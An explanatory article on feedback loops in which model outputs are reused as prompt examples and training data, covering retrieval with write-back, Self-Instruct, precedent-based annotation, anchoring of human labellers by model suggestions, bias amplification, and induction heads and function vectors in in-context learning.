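# Feedback loops when model outputs are reused as examples and training data

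## How model outputs come back as examples and training data

A feedback loop arises when an AI system's outputs become inputs to its later work. Such loops are easy to build with large language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. For example, a company that uses a model to sort customer complaints can save the answers, show them to the model as examples when similar complaints arrive, and later train a new model on the whole collection. This reuse saves labour and often improves results, but mistakes and habits in the saved answers can also influence new ones.

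### The parts of the loop

Suppose a website moderates its readers' comments and keeps an example store of 1,000 past decisions, all made by human moderators. Each decision consists of a comment and an answer, either "keep" or "remove". When a new comment arrives, software searches the store for the most similar old comments, a step called retrieval. It copies the closest few, with their answers, into the prompt, which is the text it sends to a language model. Each worked example in the prompt is called a demonstration. The model produces an answer for the new comment, and the software saves that answer to the store, a step called write-back. The saved entry is a model-made example, which can later be used as a demonstration for similar comments. Some months later, the website may also train a model on everything in the store.

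Working systems come close to reusing model outputs as examples. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky, using earlier decisions by Bluesky's moderation service as examples. In one setup, the prompt included the ten moderated posts most similar to the post under review for each label, plus ten safe posts. *Case as Judge* (2026) uses a library of cases to moderate without training a model, and reports that its results still depend on the library's accuracy, coverage, balance and freshness.

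Write-back quickly changes the library's make-up. After the model has added *n* decisions to the 1,000 human ones, the human share is 1,000 / (1,000 + *n*), which is 80% after 250 added decisions, 50% after 1,000 and 10% after 9,000. The human share of retrieved examples can fall much sooner. If readers start arguing about an event that the human moderators never dealt with, nearly all the close matches will be model-made, even while most of the library is still human-made.

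Suppose also that, without examples, the model tends to remove comments that contain mild swearing aimed at nobody, although the human moderators kept such comments. Whether that tendency spreads through the store or fades depends on how each part of the loop works.

### Finding similar cases

Retrieval systems need to measure how similar two texts are, and most use embeddings to do it. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to counts of which words occur near which others. "Cherry" and "strawberry" both appear often near "pie" and seldom near "computer", so their lists of counts are similar.

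The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows from the same point:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the arrows' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but this example uses two. The new comment, "Only a fool would believe this", has the embedding (3, 1). The store holds "You'd have to be an idiot to buy that", with embedding (2, 1) and the answer "remove", and "Thanks, the recipe worked", with embedding (1, 3) and the answer "keep". The new comment's similarity to the stored insult is 7 / (√10 × √5), or about 0.99, and its similarity to the recipe comment is 6 / (√10 × √10), or 0.60, so the software retrieves the insult first. With 1,000 stored comments, a computer can score them all. Very large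 stores use indexes that find approximate nearest neighbours, and many systems add exact word matching to catch names and numbers.

A high similarity score between two items does not mean that the same answer is right for both. "Calling people idiots is against the rules here" shares its subject and much of its wording with the insult, but a moderator would keep it. The risk is greatest when a system copies a decision from one item to another based on similarity alone. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that grouped advertisements into clusters, had a language model review one from each, and applied its decision to the rest. The method cut the number of reviews by a factor of more than 1,000 and caught twice the share of violations that an older, non-LLM model had caught. Its success depended heavily on the representations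 used to form the clusters. This is to be expected, because a wrong decision about one advertisement is applied to its whole cluster.

### Turning stored answers into training data

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Three common training methods can use a store of past decisions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on inputs paired with answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more probable. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the loss to be minimised as the average of −log π(c\*, y\* | x), where x is the question, c\* the reference reasoning, y\* the reference answer, and π the probability that the model assigns to them. The formula does not include who wrote y\*, so an answer written by a model counts as much as one written by a human.

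Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same input, one chosen and one rejected. It makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The moderation store provides such a pair whenever a moderator overturns the model's decision.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained on people's preferences or from a mechanical check such as running code. Stored answers can still matter because they are often the standard for scoring new ones.

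### Through a person, a prompt or the weights

A model's output can return to the data through a person who sees it. A moderator who reads the model's suggested "remove" before deciding may lean towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. This can happen from the very first suggestion, and the resulting decision is stored under the moderator's name. Some projects deliberately pass outputs through people. Van Duijn and colleagues describe pipelines in which a model drafts a text, human raters edit it, and the edited version seeds a larger synthetic dataset. Hiding the suggestions protects only later decisions. To repair earlier ones, the website needs a log of what each moderator saw, and somebody has to judge the affected comments afresh, but this can't undo changes in what the moderators have come to regard as normal.

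The route through the prompt is nearly as fast and doesn't depend on influencing a person. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents PatchRAG, a system that retrieves past feedback and places it in the prompt, so feedback can affect answers as soon as it enters the memory, with no change to the weights. The operator can delete an entry, but by then it may have served as a demonstration for twenty further decisions, which write-back has also saved. In *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, a survey that also covers the memories of AI agents, Gou (2026) notes that writing to memory can entrench an error, and that forgetting an item requires tracking whatever the system derived from it. For the moderation store, that means recording which examples were in the prompt for every saved answer.

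Outputs return more slowly through the weights, because the operator has to gather data and run the training. Van Duijn and colleagues put fine-tuning at minutes to hours and pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, at weeks or months. After training, the effect no longer depends on retrieval, so the model may remove mild swearing even when its prompt contains no examples, and deleting an entry from the store does not change the model. The dependable remedy is to go back to an earlier saved copy of the weights, clean the data and train again. If the training put its changes into an adapter, a small set of added weights, the operator can detach it, but this also removes everything useful that the adapter learned. Repeatedly training on model output also risks model collapse, in which rare content and fidelity gradually disappear.

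### Self-Instruct and its successors

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential system, reused a model's outputs both as examples in its prompts and as training data. The researchers wanted GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to follow instructions without paying people to write thousands of them. They started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step, the software showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool as examples, six written by humans and two generated earlier by GPT-3, and GPT-3 produced new ones. The software added a new instruction to the pool only if its overlap with every existing instruction was below 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1.

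The six-to-two quota kept the human share of examples in later prompts at three quarters. GPT-3 produced 52,445 instructions, so human-written ones made up only about 0.3% of the total, and purely random draws would have filled those prompts almost entirely with model-made text. The quota applied only to instructions. When GPT-3 wrote the inputs and answers to go with them, its demonstrations came from a fixed set of human seed tasks, so no model-written answer served as an example for another answer. Wang and colleagues then used the answers as training data, fine-tuning GPT-3 on 82,439 of its own worked examples.

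Many of those examples were wrong. One author checked 200 and found a valid task in 92% of them but an acceptable answer in only 58%; every part was valid in 54%. The tuned model still scored 39.9 on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks, against 6.8 for the original GPT-3 and 40.8 for an OpenAI model trained with human annotations. Wang and colleagues note that most of the faulty examples had the right format or were partly correct. The original model mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should, so learning the format alone could improve its score a great deal. The result is much weaker evidence that a model could learn a fine distinction, such as which swearing to allow, from answers with a similar error rate.

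For classification tasks, GPT-3 tended to write inputs that all had the same label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences. The project addressed this by choosing the label first and then having GPT-3 write an input to match.

The chipmaker NVIDIA's *Build Continuous Refining AI Agents with Data Flywheels*, updated in April 2026, describes commercial software that collects logs of a model at work and uses them in the same two ways, as prompt examples and for fine-tuning, with no labelled data or human curation. NVIDIA's *Build Efficient AI Agents Through Model Distillation* reports a customer-service test that tried the two uses separately. Smaller models either received a few logged answers in the prompt or went through supervised fine-tuning on the logs. A fine-tuned model with 1 billion weights reached 98% of the original 70-billion-weight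 model's accuracy at calling the right software tools. The large model's answers supplied both the training data and the evaluation data, so a mistake that the small model copied could be counted as correct.

Zhao and colleagues made the process more reliable by running code. Their model sees some of its own past programming tasks in the prompt, along with an instruction to write different ones. Python runs each proposed program to establish the true output, the model tries to solve the task, and reinforcement learning trains it both to propose and to solve tasks. The reward for proposing a task is zero if the model always or never solves it; otherwise it is one minus the success rate, which favours hard but solvable tasks. Two models with 7 billion weights gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on average in mathematics. In later work on this approach, *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a proposed task when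 training on it would move the weights in a similar direction to training on reference problems.

Reusing a model's outputs as examples can help even without training, if the outputs are checked first. *Evolving Demonstration Optimization for Chain-of-Thought Feature Transformation* (2026) had a language model devise new variables for data tables and saved only the proposals that performed well when tested. On two datasets, with the same number of tests, this loop improved more steadily and finished higher than a version with a fixed example library. Comment moderation has no automatic check like the Python interpreter. Someone has to decide whether a comment breaks the rules, which makes it easy to mistake agreement for correctness.

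### Consistency and accuracy

Consistency means giving similar answers to similar cases. Accuracy means agreeing with an independent standard of correctness. A store can raise one while lowering the other. Suppose the model once removed "Damn this weather" and write-back saved the decision. Four similar comments now arrive, all allowed by the site's rules. For simplicity, assume the software retrieves only the closest example, which is the weather comment each time, and the model repeats that decision and removes all four.

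| New comment | Right answer | Without the store | With the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Damn, it's cold today" | keep | keep | remove |
| "Where is the damn bus?" | keep | keep | remove |
| "Damn, what a goal" | keep | remove | remove |
| "This damn printer again" | keep | keep | remove |

Without the store, three of the four answers are right, and three of the six possible pairs of answers match. With the store, all six pairs match, but all four answers are wrong. If the saved decision had been "keep", all four answers would have been right and consistency would have risen by the same amount, so a rise in consistency doesn't show whether the answers became more accurate.

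Measurement researchers also separate reliability from validity. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) defines reliability as getting the same results on repeated trials and treats it as necessary for validity but not sufficient. It adds that even with 95% accuracy, conclusions can be badly biased if the errors follow a pattern. For example, 1,000 moderation decisions at 95% accuracy include 50 errors. These may do little harm if they are scattered, but if they all fall among 100 comments on one subject, half the decisions on that subject are wrong.

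Asking more models does not settle the matter. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) observes that models used as annotators tend to agree with one another more than people do and have their own biases, and that disagreement among people can itself be informative on contested questions such as hate speech. Because models may agree due to a shared bias, *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) recommends using models from different families, varying the prompts and adding occasional human checks. For the moderation site, the people doing the human check must judge a sample of comments without seeing the store's answers or the model's suggestion.

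## Showing annotators similar past cases

Annotators are people who label data, such as moderators who choose between "keep" and "remove". They often label the same item differently even when they follow the same written rules, because the rules leave room for interpretation. Showing them how others decided similar cases can reduce these differences and make their labels more accurate. How well this works depends on who made the earlier decisions and whether annotators must follow them or only consider them.

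### Deciding by precedent

Courts in common-law countries face the same problem and rely on precedent, letting earlier decisions guide later ones. Caputo notes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2024) that precedent is distinctive because it sometimes makes judges follow decisions they disagree with. In *Case Law Grounding* (2025), Chen and Zhang turned the idea into a procedure for labelling online comments.

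Software retrieves the 15 past cases closest to the new one, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The annotator marks each as a precedent if it is similar enough in the ways that matter to support the same decision, and otherwise as not applying. The software then adopts the most common decision among the precedents. If there is a tie, it uses the closest case with one of the tied decisions. If the annotator marks no precedents, it adopts the decision from the closest of all 15 cases.

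Suppose the comment "What the hell happened to the weather?" reaches the moderation site from the previous section. The annotator marks five of the 15 retrieved comments as precedents because they also contain mild swearing that isn't aimed at anyone. Past moderators kept three of them and removed two, so the decision is "keep". The annotator judges only which comments are similar. In the version for language models, a model judges the similarity of each retrieved case in a separate prompt, and the software counts the results in the same way.

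Chen and Zhang compared this procedure with written rules in five groups. Three were Reddit communities, where 35 members judged comments and the right answer was what the moderators had actually done. The other two were made up of 60 paid crowdworkers, who rated the toxicity of posts on a five-point scale. Both crowdworker groups had seen toxic posts online, but only one had been a target of them. For them, the right answer was the average rating from similar people in an earlier survey. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with written rules.

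| Group | People, bound by precedent | Language model, bound by precedent | People, shown cases but free to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 | not significant |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 | not significant |
| Crowdworkers never targeted | +16.7 | +23.6 | not significant |
| Crowdworkers targeted | +19.1 | +20.8 | not significant |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3, not significant | +10.6, not significant | +20.0 |

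The individual figures are imprecise, because annotators judged comments in batches of ten and the human result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch. The pattern across groups is more convincing than any one number. In the Reddit tests, accuracy meant only predicting what the moderators would do, because the same moderators supplied both the precedents and the right answers. If they had shared a bias, the procedure would have reproduced it and still scored well.

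For the last column, the same annotators, looking at the same cases, also gave their own decisions after marking the precedents. These decisions did not have to follow the precedents, and in four groups they were not significantly better than decisions based on written rules. This is probably because annotators who can decide freely return to their personal standards. An annotator who dislikes swearing may correctly mark three "keep" decisions as precedents and still answer "remove". People with different tastes can agree more easily on whether two comments are alike than on whether a comment is acceptable. However, Chen and Zhang compared each version only with the rules, not with the other version, and their samples were small, so seeing the cases may have helped a little without the study detecting it.

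In r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts, the result was reversed, and decisions improved significantly only when annotators were free to depart from the precedents. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's moderators were lenient even in doubtful cases, such as stories they suspected were invented, which left less ambiguity for precedents to resolve. This could explain why binding precedents added little, but not why reading the cases helped so much. Perhaps annotators learned the community's general attitude from a run of lenient decisions, even when no single case matched closely.

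The number of retrieved cases also affected accuracy. Chen and Zhang simulated smaller sets by discarding the more distant precedents. Accuracy was erratic with only one or three cases, and on r/Games it was still improving at ten. Counting several precedents also limits the damage from a single bad one.

Counting precedents gives much less protection when the bad ones share a cause. The procedure treats every stored decision as reliable, which was reasonable when the store held only human decisions. Suppose write-back has since added the model's removals of mild swearing, and the annotator marks six precedents as similar to a new comment, two human "keep" decisions and four model-made "remove" decisions. The count gives "remove". The annotator has made no mistake, because all six comments are similar to the new one. The four stored removals are wrong, and the procedure does not require anyone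 to check them.

### Experts' examples and neighbours' labels

Retrieved examples can also supply knowledge that annotators lack. In *DEXA*, Zlabinger, Sabou and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to highlight the words in medical trial reports that described the participants, treatments or outcomes. Beside each sentence, the workers saw the three most similar sentences from a set of 1,636 that experts had labelled.

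The researchers measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If two people agree on 90% of items and chance alone would produce 80%, kappa is 0.5. Workers who saw the examples averaged 0.68, compared with 0.40 for workers who had only general instructions and a few fixed examples. Zlabinger and colleagues took the 0.40 from an earlier study, which used a different interface and had 403 workers, while their own had 26. Workers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so part of the gap may be due to differences between the workers.

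Combining the votes of three workers for each of 426 test sentences produced these kappas:

| Words to highlight | With experts' examples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Treatments | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Outcomes | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Adding more workers generally helped less than showing workers examples. A majority vote over all the available labels from the earlier study, about 11 per sentence, left kappa for treatments at 0.46 and lowered kappa for outcomes to 0.31. Simple voting removes scattered errors, but not a misunderstanding that most workers share. A method that gave more weight to reliable workers did better and, for participants, outperformed showing workers examples.

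Retrieval did not always find a helpful example. For a sentence reporting that most of a group "had no admission" during the study, the closest match only mentioned patients' admission to a hospital unit. Workers found at least one example useful for 64% to 78% of sentences, depending on the task, and agreed more with the experts on those sentences. The higher agreement may be partly because sentences with a close match are easier to label.

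Another approach uses nearby human labels to improve a model's suggestions before an annotator sees them. The system in Huang, Jin and colleagues' *ARAIDA* (2024) combines two predictions for each item *x*:

F(x) = λ f(x) + (1 − λ) g(x)

Here f is the model's prediction and g is a vote among the 20 nearest items that people have labelled, with closer items counting for more. The weight λ is an estimate of how likely the model is to be right, based on its record with those neighbours. If the model has often been wrong about similar items, the neighbours' labels get most of the weight.

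The share of correct suggestions rose by 11.02% in relative terms, averaged over several models and four datasets. Huang and colleagues present this as an equal reduction in human corrections, but the two can differ considerably. For one simple model labelling film reviews, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 79.3%, which is 13% more correct suggestions and 31% fewer wrong ones.

These tests used the datasets' own labels in place of human annotators, so the simulated annotator corrected every wrong suggestion. In real use, an annotator may approve a wrong suggestion, which then enters the store and influences suggestions for similar items. Huang and colleagues also tested a version with ten simulated annotators who each made random mistakes up to 30% of the time, and their method still beat the model alone. However, a majority vote cancels most random mistakes but can't correct an error that all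 ten annotators make by accepting the same wrong suggestion.

### Reviewing earlier decisions

Annotators can also become more consistent by revisiting their own decisions. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked 643 people to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments. Everyone first made all their estimates without help, then reviewed them under one of five procedures. Two groups reviewed their estimates one by one, either unaided or with price predictions from a statistical model. The other three groups reviewed pairs of apartments. One group saw random pairs, while the other two saw pairs that software chose because the person had probably ranked them differently from most people. One of these last two groups was also told about the disagreement.

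The researchers measured accuracy by how far each estimate was from the real asking price, and consistency by how far it was from the average estimate of all participants. The table shows how much closer people's estimates came to each after the review.

| Review procedure | Gain in accuracy | Gain in consistency |
|---|---|---|
| One by one, unaided | not significant | not significant |
| One by one, with model's prediction | $104,863 | $122,188 |
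| Random pairs | not significant | not significant |
| Chosen pairs | $33,132 | $26,486 |
| Chosen pairs, with notice of disagreement | $28,054 | $26,314 |

Reviewing estimates without help achieved little. The model's advice had the largest effect, and people who received it changed 67% of their estimates, compared with 29% in the unaided review. The advice was good because the model had learned from the real prices of other apartments, so both accuracy and consistency rose. Equally persuasive bad advice could have made the estimates more consistent but less accurate.

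The software that selected the pairs had learned only from other people's opinions about which of two apartments cost more, so the method might also be useful for tasks such as moderation, where nobody has a list of true answers to train on. Telling participants that they disagreed with the majority had no measurable added effect, so showing them the right two cases side by side was enough. A moderation site could show a moderator two similar comments that they had treated differently, and let them decide which decision to change. The method still depends on the majority being mostly right. In this experiment, the software's rankings matched the real order of prices for 88.5% of pairs.

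### When a model suggests the label

A suggested label affects annotators more directly than a similar case does, because it answers the question they are considering. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much this anchoring changes a set of labels. They recruited 410 annotators to label quotations from recorded community conversations. The main set contained 200 quotations from New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quotation.

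Some annotators worked unaided. Others saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4, shown as a line of text, a line of text that named AI as the source, or highlighted options on the form. The next table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the annotators also chose.

| Annotators choosing the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
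| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting suggestions. Highlighting produced the most unanimity, at 38%. Naming AI as the source did not prevent the effect. Suggestions from the open model Llama had a smaller but still strong effect, with at least three annotators choosing 65% of its labels.

The suggestions did not save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per quotation without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and reported understanding the task better. Simple comprehension checks found no difference between the groups, so the checks gave no evidence that people with suggestions had stopped paying attention.

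The suggestions also changed the apparent results. Unaided annotators found only four quotations in which people said they had based their vaccination decision on data, which made this the rarest personal motive. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19, which tied the motive for second most common. A public health department could draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

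The effect on measured performance was just as large. Researchers often score a model with F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's labels that also appear in the reference set, with recall, the share of the reference labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model applies a label to ten quotations and unaided annotators apply it to ten, five of them the same. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If new annotators see the model's suggestions and choose eight of its ten quotations plus two others, F1 rises to 0.8, although the model has not changed. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when it was scored against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions instead of labels from unaided annotators. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 with annotators who had seen its suggestions.

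Agreement between annotators normally counts as evidence of quality because people working separately seldom make the same mistake. Suppose five people label an item alone, and each has a 20% chance of choosing a certain wrong label. At least three will choose it about 6% of the time, and all five will choose it about 0.03% of the time. If all five instead see that label as a suggestion and each has a 70% chance of accepting it, those figures rise to about 84% and 17%. High agreement then shows mainly that everyone saw the same suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues point out that anyone who still treats it as a sign of quality needs separate grounds for believing that the model is more correct than people.

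The model might be more correct. Unaided annotators showed only low to medium agreement on these subjective labels, so their majority vote is not a reliable standard, and some of the suggestions may have corrected real oversights. The experiment shows how strongly suggestions change labels, but not whether those changes are improvements or errors. Schroeder and colleagues also note that experts, or people who know the community well, might resist suggestions more than crowdworkers do.

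### When people's judgements train the model

People can also influence a model that then influences people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this with a task that had a known right answer. Fifty people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but people gave that answer 53% of the time.

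The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgements, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups. To find out why the bias had grown, they trained the same kind of network on other sets of labels. In this table, bias is the number of percentage points by which the share of "more sad" answers exceeded 50%.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in labels | Bias of network |
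|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| People's judgements | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random labels with a slight lean to "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The bias grew most when the labels were noisy. A network is trained to match its labels, and it does this best by using the faces if they reliably predict the label. When the labels are random, the faces don't help, so the best strategy is to give the more common answer every time. A network trained on random labels with a three-point lean towards "more sad" therefore always gives that answer. Moderation data could have the same weakness if human decisions on borderline comments are inconsistent and lean slightly towards removal.

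Next, a new group of 50 people did the task alongside the network. They gave their own answer first, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. When the two answers differed, participants switched 33% of the time. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" also rose over the session, from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answers for the same faces, so they had absorbed its tendency to answer "more sad" and were not simply copying it.

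When a group of people replaced the network in the same procedure, they learned from the first group's answers without amplifying the bias. People who then saw this second group's answers as they worked kept answering "more sad" about 51% of the time. Participants' beliefs about the source also affected their answers. They answered "more sad" only 55% of the time when they thought the network was a person, and about 55% when they thought human answers came from an AI.

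In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced the average error in their own first answers from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Working with one that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. People recognised the accurate algorithm's influence but underestimated the biased one's, although the two effects were equally strong.

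In the faces task, training turned a 3-point bias into a 15-point one, and people then took on most of it, reaching 11 points by the last block. In the dots task, people took on less than a tenth of the algorithm's bias. Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they did not train a second network on the second group's answers, so their data cover only one pass through the loop. They also leave open how long the changes in people last.

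A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from text. White men made up 85% of the financial managers it drew. After looking at these pictures, participants chose a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32% before. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase. Glickman and Sharot replicated the dots and picture results in follow-up experiments.

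In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) discuss hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. This supports the idea that bias passes from a model to the people who use it. They also argue that such biases compound from one generation of models to the next, but the hiring experiments did not test what happens when people's decisions are used to train later models.

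Evidence from outside the laboratory does not show model biases simply building up in people's judgements. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of human forecasters with those of language models across categories of questions. The correlation between the two fell from 0.87 to −0.28 after ChatGPT appeared, though it should have risen if forecasters had been picking up the models' biases. A change in the kinds of questions could explain the fall, so the result doesn't rule out an influence. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost variety, while mixed groups of people and AI kept a better balance between variety and creativity. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed groups. People can pass on a model's habits, but they also contribute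 judgements that did not come from the model.

### Designing the procedure

The moderation site first has to choose whose decisions to show. The Reddit results support showing decisions by the community whose standards the site wants to apply, and DEXA supports showing experts' decisions where the task needs specialist knowledge. None of these experiments showed annotators a mixture of human and model-made examples, so its effect is uncertain. But a page of similar comments all marked "remove" is close to a suggestion, and the site would be prudent to assume that it works like one. Marking which answers came from a model is useful for later checks but may not protect annotators from being influenced, since naming AI as the source made little difference in the study by Schroeder and colleagues.

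If annotators answer before they see any past cases, the cases retrieved for that comment cannot influence their first answer. They can still benefit from seeing the cases afterwards, since participants in *(De)Noise* became much more accurate when advice arrived after their first estimates. The site should save both answers, because the difference between them shows how much the examples change people's judgements. First answers can still lose their independence over time. Glickman and Sharot's participants drifted even though they always answered first, so the site also needs some checks by people who have not been working with the model.

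Whether to make precedents binding depends on the quality of the stored decisions. Binding helped in four of Chen and Zhang's five groups, where the stored decisions were made by humans and defined the right answer. It would enforce a model's mistakes just as effectively. One compromise is to let only human-made or human-reviewed decisions count as votes and to show the rest, if at all, for information. Annotators also need a way to reject a poor match. Chen and Zhang's "doesn't apply" button lets them do this, much as a judge can distinguish an earlier case whose facts differ in an important way.

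A system that saves only final decisions loses annotators' disagreement. If precedents dictate "remove" but the annotator would have chosen "keep", the system records only another "remove". Chen and Zhang's interface also collected the annotator's own decision, which a site could save as a dissent. Repeated dissents about the same kind of comment would show where a precedent needs review. Recording a short reason would help too. Caputo observes that judges' reasons inform those who later use the case as a precedent, but Chen and Zhang left reasons out to save annotators' time.

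Finally, someone must be able to overrule a precedent. Caputo notes that in American law, following precedent is the norm but not an absolute command. If a store of past cases works by counting votes, adding a new decision is not enough to overrule the old ones. When nine similar comments are labeled "remove", one new "keep" leaves the count at nine to one. The site has to mark the nine as overruled so that they no longer count, and name the decision that replaced them. It should then review later decisions that relied on them. These are easy to find under the precedent procedure, because annotators have already marked which past cases supported each decision.

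## How a model learns from examples in its prompt

Language models change their answers when their prompts include past decisions, although their weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning. Researchers have traced parts of the process to particular components inside models, mostly models much smaller than the best current ones. Others have proposed mathematical accounts of what the whole process computes. These accounts also predict what happens when a model's examples are its own earlier answers.

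### Attention and induction heads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Almost all large language models are transformers, which update these vectors in a series of layers. Within a layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. It scores an earlier token by multiplying the current token's query by that token's key, entry by entry, and adding up the results. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

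weight of token *j* = exp(q · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m)

The head averages the values using these weights, and the layer adds the result to the current token's vector. If three tokens score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of the information comes from the token that scored 2. Researchers say the head attends to that token.

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text, with help from a head in an earlier layer. In the five tokens "blue keep red remove blue", for example, each colour comes before its label. At every position, the earlier head attends to the previous token and adds a record of it.

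| Position | Token | Record added by the earlier head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none |
| 2 | keep | "blue" came before |
| 3 | red | "keep" came before |
| 4 | remove | "red" came before |
| 5 | blue | "remove" came before |

The induction head's query at position 5 then corresponds to "blue". The key that best matches it is at position 2, which records that the previous token was "blue". The head attends to position 2 and copies the token there, "keep", making it more likely as the next token. The same rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

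The process needs two layers because the vector for "keep" at first contains no information about the colour before it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a toy two-layer transformer on pairs of items and labels and found this two-step arrangement in its weights. They proved that 19 numbers describe everything that training changes in an idealised version. Only three of them ended up large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item attend to the matching label, and one makes the model output that label.

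Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In transformers with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced it. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

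Suppose each demonstration in the moderation site's prompt ends with "Answer:" and then the decision. When the model reaches the final "Answer:", a head that matched only this token would match every demonstration and favour the more common decision. To repeat the decision from the most similar comment, the head also needs information about the text before each match.

In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) found induction heads that use this wider context. They tested three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, on artificial sequences in which the same token had different successors in different blocks. As a sequence went on, some heads in later layers began to attend to the successor from the right kind of block, while heads in earlier layers did not. With all the induction heads switched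 off, the two smaller models performed at chance, and the largest did much worse than before but stayed above chance.

### Function vectors

Copying can't explain every answer. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model can answer "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, which they call a function vector.

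They found these heads by swapping activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes a prompt. For a task such as giving a word's opposite, they recorded each head's average output over many correct prompts. Next they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They ran the model on these spoiled prompts and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. The head's score is how much this raises the probability of the right answer *y*:

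score = P(*y* | shuffled prompt, with the head's output replaced) − P(*y* | shuffled prompt)

In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, the researchers chose the ten attention heads out of 448 with the highest average scores. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. The researchers injected it by adding it to the vector of the prompt's last token, about a third of the way through the layers. In an example from *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), a model injected with the vector for opposites completes the bare prompt "good:" with "bad".

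The next table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capitals and French translation. The averages include only questions that the model had answered correctly with ten proper demonstrations.

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
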